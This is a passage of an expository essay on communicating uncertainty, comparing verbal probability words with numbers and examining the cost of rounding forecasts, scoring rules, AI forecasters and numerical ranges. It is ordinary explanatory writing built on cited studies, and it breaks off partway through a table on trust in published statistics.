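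People may rank words correctly but still misjudge how much one level differs from the next. The European avalanche scale has five levels: low, moderate, considerable, high and very high. Scientists intend the danger to rise more steeply with each level. In Swiss accident data, the risk to an individual grew about fourfold from low to moderate, and fourfold again from moderate to considerable. When Ebert's team asked 320 users of the Scottish forecasts for the chance of triggering an avalanche at each level, the median answers were 5%, 22%, 50%, 70% and 90%. These users treated the levels as roughly equal steps, and thought the risk only about doubled from moderate to considerable, compared with the fourfold increase in the Swiss data.

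### Scales that assign numbers to words

Some organisations have kept words such as "likely" and tried to standardise their meanings. ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence agencies, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven expressions, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". NATO has a similar scale with five expressions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own.

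The scales define the same words differently. "Likely" means 55% to 80% under ICD 203, 60% to 90% at NATO, and 66% to 100% at the IPCC. A 58% chance is therefore "likely" under ICD 203 but an "even chance" at NATO. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but only "unlikely" on the other two scales.

The IPCC's categories also overlap. The IPCC defines "likely" as above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "virtually certain" as above 99%, so an event with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. A reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" starts.

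Any of these scales would be too coarse for the stallholder deciding whether to rent cover. NATO's "unlikely" spans 10% to 40%, so it includes both the 15% forecast at which they should go without cover and the 30% forecast at which they should rent it. Even if readers agree on what the word means, it can't guide a decision whose threshold lies well inside that range.

Readers seldom look up the definitions of words such as "likely". When David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports with a link to a table of these definitions, people followed the link about one time in eight.

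### Putting the number beside the word

An obvious remedy is to print the range in the sentence. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities* with 924 people, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave the lowest, highest and best figures they thought the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

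The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the whole span that the two covered. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges would share 10 percentage points out of a span of 19, an agreement of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
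|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words and a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words and a range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Words and a range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people given the link or the hovering function ever used it, although the instructions mentioned it. Even among those who did, overlap was only 44% with the link and 49% with hovering.

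The result for brackets is less impressive than it looks, because people who read "very unlikely (5–20%)" could answer by copying the figures. It is therefore surprising that overlap did not come close to 100%, though part of the shortfall arises because overlap is also lower when someone gives a narrower range inside the official one. A reader who copies the figures has understood the number, but that doesn't show that the word helped.

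Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added the missing comparison, a group that saw only the numerical range. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, first saw the NATO scale. They then read an intelligence analyst's forecast of whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, for some participants, die). The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the word with its range, or as the range alone.

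| Form of the forecast | Best estimates inside the NATO range | Answers of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range | 69% | 6% |

Adding the range to the word greatly improved agreement, but people who saw only the range did just as well. The same pattern held on two other measures of agreement. Among people who saw only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or near 50%.

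Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people cannot easily connect a word with a number. About 11% of those who saw only words answered 50% and also gave 50% as the lowest and highest figures, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. These people were no less numerate than the rest. The scenario may also partly explain these answers, because the forecast concerned half of the civilians, and participants given no other figure could easily have reported that share instead of the probability. Even when the researchers removed everyone who had answered about 50%, the word alone still produced the worst agreement.

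Adding a word to a number can make readers' estimates of risk less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment in which some people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment in a word and a number (such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10"), while others saw only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who also saw the word did so by far more. The European Medicines Agency recommends this combined format. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel's review of recent research, reports that the format also fails to make patients any more satisfied with the information.

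The order of the word and the number may matter as well. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which forecasters who turned out to be wrong lost more credibility if they had written "unlikely, 20%" than if they had put the number first. An organisation that requires the word would do better to begin with the number.

### What words add to a probability

"There is a small chance that the treatment will work" and "it is unlikely that the treatment will work" could both describe a 20% chance. The first phrase makes a listener think of reasons why the treatment might succeed, and the second of reasons why it might fail. Psychologists call this property directionality. "A small chance", "possible" and "some hope" have positive directionality, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "not certain" have negative directionality.

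A phrase's directionality can change people's choices without changing the probability they have in mind. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help as when told its helpfulness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability. Under the cost-loss model, the same probability falls on the same side of each person's threshold, so at most one of the two patterns of choice can have been right for these patients.

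Most official scales use negative terms such as "unlikely" for low and middling probabilities, and this wording can affect decisions. Dhami and Mandel report that people took more precautions against a climate-related hazard when positive phrases replaced the negative ones. They protected themselves more often both when the hazard occurred and when it didn't. Whether this helps a reader depends on the price of protection and the damage it would prevent, which the writer of a public report usually cannot know. Positive phrases benefit someone who can buy cheap protection against a ruinous flood, but they harm someone who would have to buy expensive protection against a minor one.

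Numbers are not perfectly neutral either. "A 20% chance of a rise" makes a rise sound possible, so low percentages tend to have a weakly positive direction. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, used this difference in direction between numbers and words to explain why people are sometimes quicker to forgive a forecaster who used a number than one who used a word.

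In the first experiment, 258 people imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then learned that they had followed the forecast, buying the stock after a high one and not buying after a low one, and had ended up richer or poorer as a result. They rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment, with 601 people, used 25% and 75% instead and produced the same pattern.

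When advisers had given a stock a low chance of rising, the one who had used a percentage had more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose, but less if it fell. After high forecasts, the format made no difference. A general preference for numbers doesn't explain these results. Collins and Mandel argue that people heard "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and judged the adviser by whether that advice proved right. A 20% chance of a large gain is more ambiguous as advice, since some investors would take it.

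Ratings in the second experiment support the idea that people hear advice in the words. For low forecasts, people thought "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than it conveyed a probability, while the percentage did the reverse. It is unclear whether "unlikely" also gave a clearer recommendation than the percentage did, because the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on this point. The advice people inferred mattered a great deal to the adviser's credibility. Once the researchers accounted for how clear the recommendation was and whether it proved right, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome explained nothing more about that credibility.

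This is a poor way to judge a forecaster, since stocks with a 25% chance of rising should rise one time in four. It also gives forecasters a reason to choose words that protect their credibility. Dhami and Mandel report that someone who calls an event "doubtful" loses more credibility when it happens than someone who says there is "a small chance" of it. They also report that IPCC authors have admitted choosing probability terms to suit policymakers who want something they can act on.

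People also sometimes choose words out of kindness. When people were asked to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's stocks would lose value, those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to say "a small probability" than those who only wanted to inform, who more often said "evenly probable". A listener who takes the kinder phrase literally will underestimate the risk, and one who suspects kindness can't tell how much higher the real probability is.

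The seriousness of an outcome can also change how people read a word, but the direction varies, so writers cannot rely on the effect. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people's estimates of the chance of a "rare" side effect averaged 14% when it was mild and 10% when it was severe. For a "common" side effect, the averages were 50% and 43%. These modest differences may arise partly because people know that severe side effects are less frequent. In other research, people have given the same phrase a higher probability when the outcome was worse, perhaps because underestimating the chance of a disaster does more harm than overestimating it.

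Words can also change the outcome people expect. Dhami and Mandel describe experiments in which people saw a range of possible outcomes and completed statements about what was "unlikely" or "possible". They tended to pick values at the top of the range or beyond it. A reader told of a "possible" rise in sea level may therefore picture the largest projected rise. A single percentage reduced the effect, but attaching numbers to the word did not remove it.

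### Combining two forecasts

When readers combine forecasts from several sources, words can lead them to more extreme estimates than numbers do. If two doctors each put the chance of recovery at 60%, most people will settle on about 60%, but if both call recovery "likely", many will conclude that it is very likely. Dhami and Mandel, summarising research by Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig, report that people tend to average numerical forecasts but treat each extra "likely" as a further reason to expect the event. People's combined estimates predicted their decisions. Adding a numerical range to each word did not fully prevent the more extreme estimates.

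Counting is sometimes the better method. Suppose a patient would have a 50% chance of recovery without any further evidence, and each doctor has run a different and independent test that raises it to 60%. Each test multiplies the odds by 1.5 (from 1:1 to 3:2), so the two together give odds of

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. If both doctors have looked at the same scan, the second opinion adds little and the chance stays near 60%. What matters is whether the doctors share their evidence, and people who let the format decide whether they average or count will be wrong in one case or the other. With numbers, a reader can at least do the calculation once they know how the evidence overlaps.

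Words are also harder to calculate with. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which people averaged and multiplied probabilities less accurately, and more often admitted to guessing, when the probabilities were given as words rather than single numbers. Someone estimating the chance that a flight is on time and that a connection then departs as planned has to multiply two probabilities, and cannot multiply "likely" by "probable". Numerical ranges were no easier to work with than words, so assigning a range to each word would not solve this problem.

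### Do words lead to worse choices?

Most studies of verbal probabilities examine only what people think the words mean. A few also examine decisions. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) studied decisions involving real money to find out whether words affect choices only because people translate them into the wrong numbers.

The study's 200 British participants each drew a lottery ticket from each of five urns. A winning ticket paid 200 pence and a losing one paid nothing. Half learned the chance of winning as a number (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99%) and half as the corresponding IPCC phrase, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Participants named the lowest price they would accept for each ticket, and a computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence. If the offer was above the named price, the participant sold the ticket for the amount offered. Otherwise,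 the participant played the ticket. One of the five rounds, chosen at random, determined the bonus.

This procedure rewards people for naming what the ticket is worth to them, because the price they name doesn't affect the size of the offer. A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth 150 pence on average. Someone who values it at 150 but names 120 may end up selling it for 130.

When the chance of winning was medium or high, people who read it in words named lower prices for the ticket than people who read it as a number. At high chances, their prices were therefore further below the ticket's average value. Bodenberger and Thommes still found a difference when they compared only participants whose own translation of the phrase matched the number the other group had seen, so correcting the translation would not have been enough to remove it.

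They attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, people could bet on an urn with 50 black and 50 red balls or on one with 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. They preferred the first urn, although nothing suggested that the second was less favourable. A participant who translates "likely" as 75% knows that the translation could be wrong, so the ticket resembles the second urn.

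The matching is imperfect evidence because participants gave their translations after they had finished pricing. Someone who wrote 75% at the end may have had only a vague idea of "more than half" while naming a price. Selling for less than the average value isn't always a mistake, since a cautious person may prefer a certain 130 pence to a gamble worth 150 on average. But both groups had the same reasons for caution, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more timid, so the lower prices are a loss caused by the wording.

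That drawback may apply only to gains. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that people avoid ambiguity mainly when they have a moderate or high chance of winning something. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a patient would respond to a "rare" side effect, where the larger problem is that people overestimate the probability.

Dhami and Mandel cite one study of national security officials that found no sign that numbers make decision makers overconfident, a worry organisations sometimes have. Officials who received numerical probabilities did not make riskier decisions than those who received words, and were no more confident in their decisions. They were more willing to gather further information, which was desirable in their situation.

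### The case for words

People who communicate uncertainty usually choose words over numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite a count of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of probabilistic forecasts expressed the probability in words. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which family doctors used a number or a graphic in only 27% of visits where they discussed the risk of heart disease. In another survey, about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely gave numbers when discussing screening tests.

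People have some good reasons to prefer words. Words come more easily in conversation, and the difference between 60% and 75% doesn't matter in most everyday situations. Dhami and Mandel, who otherwise favour numbers, accept that words may be ideal in those situations. A less creditable reason is that "likely" is hard to prove wrong. Without numbers, a forecaster's calibration is hard to measure, and the forecaster has no record to learn from.

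Defenders of words also argue that they convey the gist. A bare percentage is often hard to evaluate, so a patient who hears "your risk is 12%" may not know whether to worry, while one who hears "your risk is low" would know not to. But a doctor who says "low" is applying their own threshold for worry instead of the patient's. Telling the patient that the average risk for someone of the same age is 20% would make the 12% easier to judge and leave the decision to the patient.

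People who find numbers difficult also have trouble with words such as "likely". In the experiments by Wintle and colleagues and by Mandel and Irwin, less numerate people's interpretations of the words matched the official meanings less closely. Dhami and Mandel cite other studies in which less numerate people distinguished less sharply between the words and were more influenced by the subject matter when interpreting them. Someone who is unsure how 5% differs from 20% will probably also be unsure how "very unlikely" differs from "unlikely".

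Ebert and colleagues set out avalanche forecasters' more specific objections to numbers. A bulletin covers a whole region, but the risk varies from slope to slope and depends on what the skier does. People may also dismiss a 10% chance of an avalanche as "unlikely", even though it would be reckless to cross a slope with that level of risk.

The first two objections apply equally to "likely", since the skier still doesn't know which slope or what behaviour it refers to. The third is harder to answer. In the road-salting game, a percentage seemed to reassure players on the one night of extreme danger, and a forecaster who calls a 10% chance "likely" may be trying to prevent that reassurance. But this means using a statement of probability as a warning, and a skier who has learned elsewhere what "likely" means will think the forecaster is exaggerating. Collins and Mandel propose giving the forecast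 as a number and the advice separately, as a reasoned argument. The salting experiments give this some support, because advice worked better when it came with the probability.

Sometimes the evidence does not support a single probability. An analyst who cannot choose between 20% and 60% would be more honest to give that range than to write "possible", which hides the problem and leaves readers to supply their own probability. A doctor with no data on how a new drug affects pregnant women would have to invent even a range. The European drug-label scale has a separate entry for such cases, "not known", which means that nobody can estimate the frequency from the available data. This wording is sensible because it describes the state of the evidence and gives readers no probability to misread.

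Readers mostly ask for numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues collected, a majority wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Researchers call the mismatch between what readers want and what speakers choose the communication mode preference paradox. But readers' preference for numbers is less clear than it seems, because the four groups in which a clear majority (57% to 95%) preferred numbers alone had to choose between words and numbers. Among 210 cancer patients who could ask for both, 38% wanted both, 28% only words and 16% only numbers.

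On the evidence from Mandel and Irwin, adding words to the numbers will not help these patients understand the risk, and the cancer-treatment experiment suggests that the words may lead them to overestimate it. A doctor can still meet their understandable wish for both by giving the probability in numbers and using words to explain what the side effect feels like, how it compares with other risks, and what the doctor would recommend.

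Speakers' reluctance to use numbers can fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, added figures to the words in its reports, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts at first resisted the figures, especially percentages, because they feared readers would think someone had calculated or measured them. According to Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, they got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their own judgements. This is one manager's account of one unit, but it suggests that habit explains part of the preference for words.

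## How precise does a stated probability need to be?

Rounding an analyst's best estimate from 62% to "about 60%" makes the forecast a little worse, and sometimes makes the reader's decision worse too. But the rounded figure looks more modest, which matters because the Canadian intelligence analysts who resisted putting figures in their reports feared that a reader who saw "62%" would think someone had measured it.

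### The cost of rounding

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If an event has true probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Even a perfect forecaster incurs the first term, because the event is uncertain, while the second is the penalty for stating the wrong figure. Saying 70% when the true probability is 62% adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to an expected score of 0.2356. Because the gap is squared, halving a rounding error cuts the penalty to a quarter.

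Rounding, by contrast, harms a decision only if it moves the probability across the reader's threshold. If the true chance of rain is 18% and the forecaster calls it "about 25%", the stallholder with the 20% threshold pays $100 for cover to avoid an expected loss of $90, and is $10 worse off on average. If the true chance is 62% and the forecaster calls it "about 70%", the stallholder rents cover either way, so the rounding does no harm. Yet the Brier score penalty is larger for the harmless error (0.0064) than for the harmful one (0.0049).

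The score makes more sense when a forecast has many readers. Suppose each has $500 at risk, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Calling 62% "about 70%" misleads only the 8% of readers whose thresholds lie between those figures. They buy protection that costs more than it's worth and lose an average of $20 each, or $1.60 per reader across the whole audience. In general, the average loss per reader is half the amount at risk multiplied by (p − q)², so the Brier penalty is proportional to the loss for such an audience.

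### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the project, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

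Friedman's team sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the scores. They tried two categories, to represent phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true, and three, to represent low, moderate and high confidence. With three categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They also tried seven equal categories and the seven unequal ones of ICD 203, the official US scale for words such as "likely". The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened with each set of categories.

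| Forecasters | Original score | ICD 203 scale | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding. Their percentage losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero. For example, a 99% forecast of something that happens scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 75%, the midpoint of the upper of two categories, raises the score to 0.0625, 625 times as high. Superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at 142% with two categories and 1.7% with the official scale.

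Seven categories were nearly precise enough for most forecasters. A loss of 0.7% on a score of 0.153 is about 0.001, the same as misstating every probability by three percentage points. Forecasts given in words would probably lose more accuracy than this, because the method assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its range, and they often don't.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories each person could use without a detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 categories. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both raised the number, while education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy. People who answered more questions also appeared more precise, but this may be because small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample, so the number is best read as a minimum.

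The study has other limits. The volunteers all forecast in percentages, so it didn't test whether people think differently when they have to use words. The forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, so the results are weak evidence about predictions for the next decade. The team measured the forecasts' accuracy, not the decisions people made with them.

A later essay, *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects to rounding as a test because it can improve a forecast by luck, as when a forecast moves from 75% to 77% and the event happens. The essay instead adds random noise to forecasts and looks for the amount that clearly worsens the score. By this method, forecasts from prediction markets were more precise than those from surveys, and more accurate sets of forecasts were generally more precise. The essay calls its methods shaky, but the results agree with Friedman's finding that rounding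 reduces the accuracy of skilled forecasters more than that of others.

### Do AI forecasters need a fine scale?

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that performed indistinguishably from superforecasters. Rounding such systems' forecasts might waste a good deal of information. Two studies from 2026 tested the related question of whether AI models give better answers on a finer scale.

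In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six AI models to answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, so most of the scale's precision went unused. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the 0 to 100 scale for every model, while a scale from 0 to 5 was the worst.

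In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that coarser scales increased AI models' errors on problems where Bayes' theorem gives the correct probability. The two results are compatible, because Dai and Wang measured discrimination while Jhang measured the distance from a known answer. A calculated probability of 8.3% loses accuracy when it is rounded to fit a coarse scale, but a rating of how likely an exam answer is to be right may contain much less detail to lose.

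Neither study rounded AI forecasts of world events as Friedman's team did with human ones, so the cost of doing so is still unclear.

### Small differences near 0% and 100%

In a population of a million, a 1% risk affects about 10,000 people and a 0.1% risk about 1,000, even though the gap between 1% and 0.1% looks trivial beside the one between 70% and 62%.

Suppose a factory owner can pay $500 to prevent a fire that would cost $100,000. The protection is worth buying if the chance of fire is above 0.5%. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $1,000, so an owner who believes a forecast of 0.1% and goes without protection will be $500 worse off on average. Rounding to whole percentages can cause similar losses, because it turns 0.4% into 0%, and at 0% no precaution is worth any money. Precision also matters near 100%, since a machine that works 99% of the time fails ten times as often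 as one that works 99.9% of the time.

The Brier score barely penalizes such errors. Stating 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.000081 to the expected score, about one-eightieth of the penalty for stating 70% when it is 62%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that average Brier scores can therefore hide skill at forecasting rare events. Someone who correctly gives every event in a set a 1% chance would average 0.0099, while someone who says 0% every time would average 0.01.

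The logarithmic score is more sensitive to these differences. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, stating 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the expected score by 0.020, and stating 70% instead of 62% lowers it by 0.021, so the two errors are about equally bad. But a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Friedman and colleagues mainly used the Brier score to avoid this problem, since 19% of their forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

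On everyday questions, the choice of score may not matter much. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one AI model on news questions, rewarding each copy with a different score. The copy trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, but its Brier score (0.1653) was almost the same as that of the copy trained on the Brier score (0.1648). More than a quarter of the events in these questions happened, so the experiment didn't test forecasts of very rare events.

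In Friedman's data, superforecasters gained most from precision when their forecasts were close to 0% or 100%. Rounding their forecasts into seven equal categories worsened their scores by an average of 86% for forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, but by only 2% for those near 50%. Rounding to the ICD 203 scale worsened their scores less overall because its top and bottom categories are narrow.

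Other forecasters gained much less from precision at the extremes. Across everyone in the study, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score and also improved the average logarithmic score. Many people had evidently been overconfident, and rounding moved their forecasts towards the middle. Extra digits are therefore most valuable at the extremes, where ordinary forecasters are least able to supply them.

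AI models also have trouble with rare events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using a city-building computer game. They paused each city and replayed its future 1,000 times with different random events. The share of replays in which a disaster struck, for example, gave its true probability, so they could calculate (p − q)² directly. For rarer events, they used the logarithmic score. On 940 questions about events with an average probability of 1.5%, the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model would have scored better by answering 5% each time, although choosing that figure would have required knowing that all the events were rare.

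More capable models overestimated less. The researchers ran the models with little reasoning and showed them only a written report on each city, so better forecasts may be possible. But if a model gives a 10% chance to an event whose probability is 1.5%, that error matters much more than the number of digits in the forecast.

### What readers infer from exact figures

Precision also affects what readers think of a forecaster. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) showed people answers to numerical questions, some exact, such as "2,611 miles", and others round, such as "2,600 miles". According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, people thought those who gave the exact answers were more confident.

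In a second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items with help from audience suggestions such as "$60" or "$63". They then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had given more exact figures.

This preference is partly reasonable. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who gave estimates with more significant figures tended to be more confident and more accurate. The number of figures also provided information beyond people's stated confidence. A listener who knows nothing else about two advisers may therefore do well to choose the one who says $63.

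But an adviser who knows this can add digits to attract clients. *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the 2014 study, warns that charlatans may use false precision to seem like experts. Readers would then trust the forecast more even though it was no better.

The experiments dealt with distances and prices, so their results may not carry over to probabilities. A forecaster who says "51.3%" sounds sure of the estimate but is clearly unsure about the event. Still, an extra digit may well make readers think someone has measured the probability.

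### Digits beyond the forecaster's skill

*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a hypothetical forecaster, Omar, who puts the chance of a missile test at "24.566%". Events that Omar puts at 5% happen just as often as those Omar puts at 15%. Suppose both happen 10% of the time, and a stallholder uses Omar's rain forecasts to decide whether to rent cover for $60. Rain would cost the stallholder $500 without cover, so renting is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 12%. When Omar forecasts 15%, the stallholder pays $60 to avoid an expected loss of $50. Rounding both forecasts to 10% would save $10 on average on each of those days.

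Mark Lowenthal makes a broader version of this objection in an intelligence textbook that Friedman and colleagues quote, warning that numbers suggest "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. When the team replaced all tournament forecasts between 57% and 71% with a single figure, scores worsened by 2.3% on average across all forecasters and by 7.0% for superforecasters. Differences within that range, which includes both of Lowenthal's figures, therefore carried some information.

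Showing that 62% is better than 60% is harder. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which typical forecasters in the tournaments favoured multiples of 10%, while superforecasters often used single percentage points. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly worsened superforecasters' scores but not other forecasters'. Rounding to the nearest 5% had no significant effect, even on superforecasters' scores.

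*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay that defends exact figures, argues that these losses were real but too small to detect. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If forecasts are spread evenly between multiples of 10%, rounding to the nearest multiple adds an average of

0.1² / 12 ≈ 0.0008

to the Brier score. A forecaster whose figures are typically wrong by 10 percentage points already pays a penalty of 0.01, so the extra cost would be hard to notice. For rounding to the nearest 5%, it would be only 0.0002.

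According to the essay, a digit can also be informative even if the forecaster can't reliably tell neighbouring figures apart. Someone torn between 10% and 15% who leans towards 10% might say 12%. Rounding this to 10% discards their doubt about whether the figure should be higher. Rounding also affects any calculation that uses the forecast. If the value of a famine prevention programme is proportional to the chance of famine, replacing 12% with 10% reduces the programme's estimated value by a sixth.

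These arguments are convincing for forecasters when the events they give higher probabilities do happen more often, but they don't apply to Omar, whose digits are noise. If a forecaster's probabilities are merely too extreme, correcting them using the forecaster's record is better than rounding them, because it preserves their ranking.

Readers may still mistake an exact figure for a reliable one. A commenter on *Confidence confusion* writes that saying 31.5% may mislead people about the forecaster's confidence, while saying 30% misleads them about the best estimate. The essay on resilience suggests giving the exact figure and saying how much it might change, as in "12%, but with another five hours' work I'd expect to move by 6 points". The experiments on night-time cold described earlier offer some support for this, since people made more cautious decisions when they learned that forecasters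 were less sure of their figures.

The extra explanation isn't always worth the reader's time. According to the essay, someone going into town can just say they will be back in about a quarter of an hour. A forecaster can also round safely when the figure isn't near any reader's threshold for acting. But if a reader would act at 12% and not at 10%, rounding could change the decision. The forecaster's doubt about the figure is then a reason to spend those five hours on it, if there is time.

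## Do ranges improve decisions, and do they cost trust?

A forecaster who doubts that the chance of a famine is exactly 12% can give a range of 6% to 18%. Many scientists and officials hesitate to do this because they fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that such openness may build trust. Experiments have tested both views, and the results depend on which of several purposes the range is used for.

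### Outcomes, probabilities and evidence

A range can describe a quantity, as in "tonight's low will be between 2 and 6 degrees", or a probability, as in "the chance of frost is 20 to 40%". Forecasters can also express doubt without giving a range, by commenting on their evidence, as in "we have few weather stations in this valley".

The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles et al., 2019) distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is doubt about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, so bounds on a quantity or a probability express it. Indirect uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the knowledge behind the claim. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty. Doubts about the forensic expert's competence, or about whether someone contaminated the DNA sample, are indirect.

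Medical reviews often report both a confidence interval and a rating of the evidence's quality. In one Cochrane review that van der Bles and colleagues describe, cancer patients who received immunotherapy had a 6% lower risk of dying in a given period. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17% lower to 6% higher, and the reviewers rated the evidence as high quality. The interval expresses direct uncertainty, and the rating expresses indirect uncertainty. Readers need both because a narrow interval from badly run trials may be further from the truth than a wide one from good trials.

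Experts can sometimes convert indirect uncertainty into direct uncertainty by estimating how far a study's flaws could have biased its result and widening the interval to match.

### What the bounds leave out

A range is incomplete unless it comes with how often such ranges contain the outcome. Suppose a gardener's seedlings die if the temperature falls below 2 degrees, and covering them is worthwhile when the chance of that is above 20%. The forecast low is 2 to 6 degrees, and actual lows fall below the forecast range as often as above it. If the range contains the actual low on 80% of nights, the chance of a low below 2 is 10%, and the gardener can leave the seedlings uncovered. If it contains the low on only half of nights, the chance is 25%, and the gardener should cover them.

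People often ignore this rate. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, they judge a forecast correct if the outcome falls anywhere within the range, even exactly on a bound, whatever the stated confidence. People who produce ranges have similar trouble. Software developers who estimated how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked to be 50%, 75% or 90% sure.

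Readers also disagree about which values in a range are most likely. Many assume all are equally likely. In a study of a chemical in drinking water, Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic told people that the most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million, but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct. Other readers misunderstand what the bounds represent, like those who took the ends of a temperature range for the daytime high and the night-time low.

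The effect of ranges on feelings is equally hard to predict. Van der Bles and colleagues describe experiments in which people worried more about colon cancer when a text gave their risk as "5% to 13%" than when it gave 9%. When a bar graph showed the same range, they worried less than with the single figure. A follow-up comparing text alone with text plus a graph found no difference.

### Trust in a figure and in its source

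Four online experiments and a field test measured how ranges affect trust in published statistics (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text said an official report had estimated that 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group saw only this figure. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales across the three topics.

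| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
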